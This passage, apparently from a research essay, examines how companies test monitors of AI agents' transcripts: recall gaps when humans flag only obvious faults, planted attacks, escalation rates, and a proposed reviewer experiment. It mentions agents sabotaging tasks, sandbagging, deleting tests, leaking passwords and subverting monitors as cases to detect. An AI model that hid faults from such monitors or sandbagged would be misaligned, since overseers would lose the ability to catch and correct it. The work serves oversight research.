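OpenAI's evidence was that the monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI found a different weakness in this evidence, which is that employees may notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose agents commit 20 obvious faults and 80 well-hidden ones, and employees report only obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 20 obvious faults and 8 hidden ones would flag everything the employees reported, but its recall would be 28%.

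GovAI therefore asks companies to publish the share of agents' output that they monitor, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. The delay depends partly on the form of the report, because that affects how long alerts wait for a reader. An alert that arrives within 30 minutes is of little use if it then waits three weeks. One person would need about four weeks to work through the queue above with full readings, but less than one week with marked passages.

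The share that reviewers escalate isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer who escalates everything would score 100%. Companies would also have to report how often reviewers escalate harmless transcripts that the monitor flagged. GovAI's recommendations don't include this figure.

A small number of planted attacks also leaves much uncertainty about the escalation rate. If a company plants 50 attacks, 45 reach reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 36, the overall rate is 72%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

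GovAI's last recommendation is that planted attacks should resemble those a real model might attempt, since otherwise the figures are of little use. This is hard. The sandbagging examples in the Hall and Thompson pilot, for instance, typically came from telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might write something quite different.

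In October, OpenAI listed three ways of testing its monitoring: recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Audits use real transcripts, but they can't measure recall when faults are very rare. In the worked queue, the monitor cleared 98,991 transcripts, one of which was bad. Reading 1,000 of them, chosen at random, would take 167 hours and have a 1% chance of finding the bad one. Planted faults avoid this problem because the team knows how many there are.

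monika_j and Hobbhahn want the independent evaluators they propose to test six claims about monitoring, starting with coverage. That is a sensible place to start, since even a perfect monitor catches nothing in a part of the company where nobody has installed it. They also ask whether anyone would disclose the incident properly if an agent subverted its monitor. Their first pilot toward this kind of evaluation is with OpenAI.

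### A test with planted faults

GovAI's figures would show how well one company's process works, but not whether its reviewers would do better with another kind of report. Testing that requires randomly assigning reviewers to different kinds of reports. Hall and Thompson measured the AI auditors, not the people who would act on the auditors' findings, and the experiments with fact-checkers, moderators and baggage screeners didn't use agent transcripts.

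A suitable experiment needs four groups. All of them can read the whole transcript, and the monitor's output is the same for everyone except for the parts that the screen hides:

| | No location | Step number and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Transcript only | Location only |
| Score | Score only | Score and location |

Measuring over-reliance requires the group that sees only the transcript. To keep the effect of the monitor's reason separate from that of the location, the reason should be either hidden from all four groups or shown only to a fifth.

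The transcripts have to include the situations in which a report can mislead. Variations on the deleted test would cover most of them:

| What happened in the run | What the monitor reports | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke the rule and deleted the test | A high score and step 41 | Whether a correct report helps |
| The same | A high score and step 38 | Whether people recover from a wrong mark |
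| The agent also leaked a password at step 52 | A high score and step 41 only | Whether people stop at the mark |
| The same deletion, with no leak | A low score and no mark | Whether people treat silence as clearance |
| The user had asked for the deletion | A high score and step 41 | Whether people accuse an innocent agent |

The last case is a harmless control. It works best when it has the same command and the same report as the first case and differs only in one sentence of the user's instructions. Independent annotators should read every control from beginning to end, because ordinary transcripts can contain real faults that nobody has noticed, and a reviewer who found one would be wrongly charged with a false alarm.

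Reviewers should name the fault as well as give a verdict. If the monitor wrongly marks step 38 and a reviewer reports the run because of that mark, the verdict is right but the reviewer hasn't found the actual fault. A count of correct verdicts would treat the monitor's mistake as a success.

The experiment doesn't have to be enormous. To detect a rise in the share of faults that people find from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each side of the comparison needs about

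$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

judgments of faulty transcripts. A rise from 60% to 75% requires 149. Judgments by the same person resemble one another, so if each reviewer judges 10 faulty transcripts and the correlation between those judgments is 0.05, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to 216. That is 22 reviewers on each side, or 44 in all.

The same 44 people can test the effects of both the score and the location, since half of them see a score and half see a location. Learning whether a score still adds anything once people have the location is harder, because detecting a difference of the same size between the two effects would take about four times as many people.

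The main obstacle is that faults are rare. If one transcript in ten is faulty, each reviewer reads 100 transcripts, which takes about 17 hours. If only one in 112 is faulty, each reviewer would need about 187 hours. A laboratory experiment will therefore have to use a much higher proportion of faulty transcripts than a real queue contains.

A developer could avoid this by planting faults in its reviewers' ordinary queue over several months, much as Evans and colleagues added cancer cases to a hospital's normal work. The reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. Someone outside the review team would keep a list of the planted cases and, if reviewers escalated one, step in before it led to a real response, such as shutting down an agent that had done nothing wrong.

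The four-group experiment would still understate the usefulness of scores, because it gives everyone the same transcripts to judge. A second experiment could give each group the same 1,009 flagged transcripts and 34 hours, and let them choose which to open and how much of each to read. It would measure how many planted faults each group caught, and how many harmless agents it accused, in the time a real team might have.
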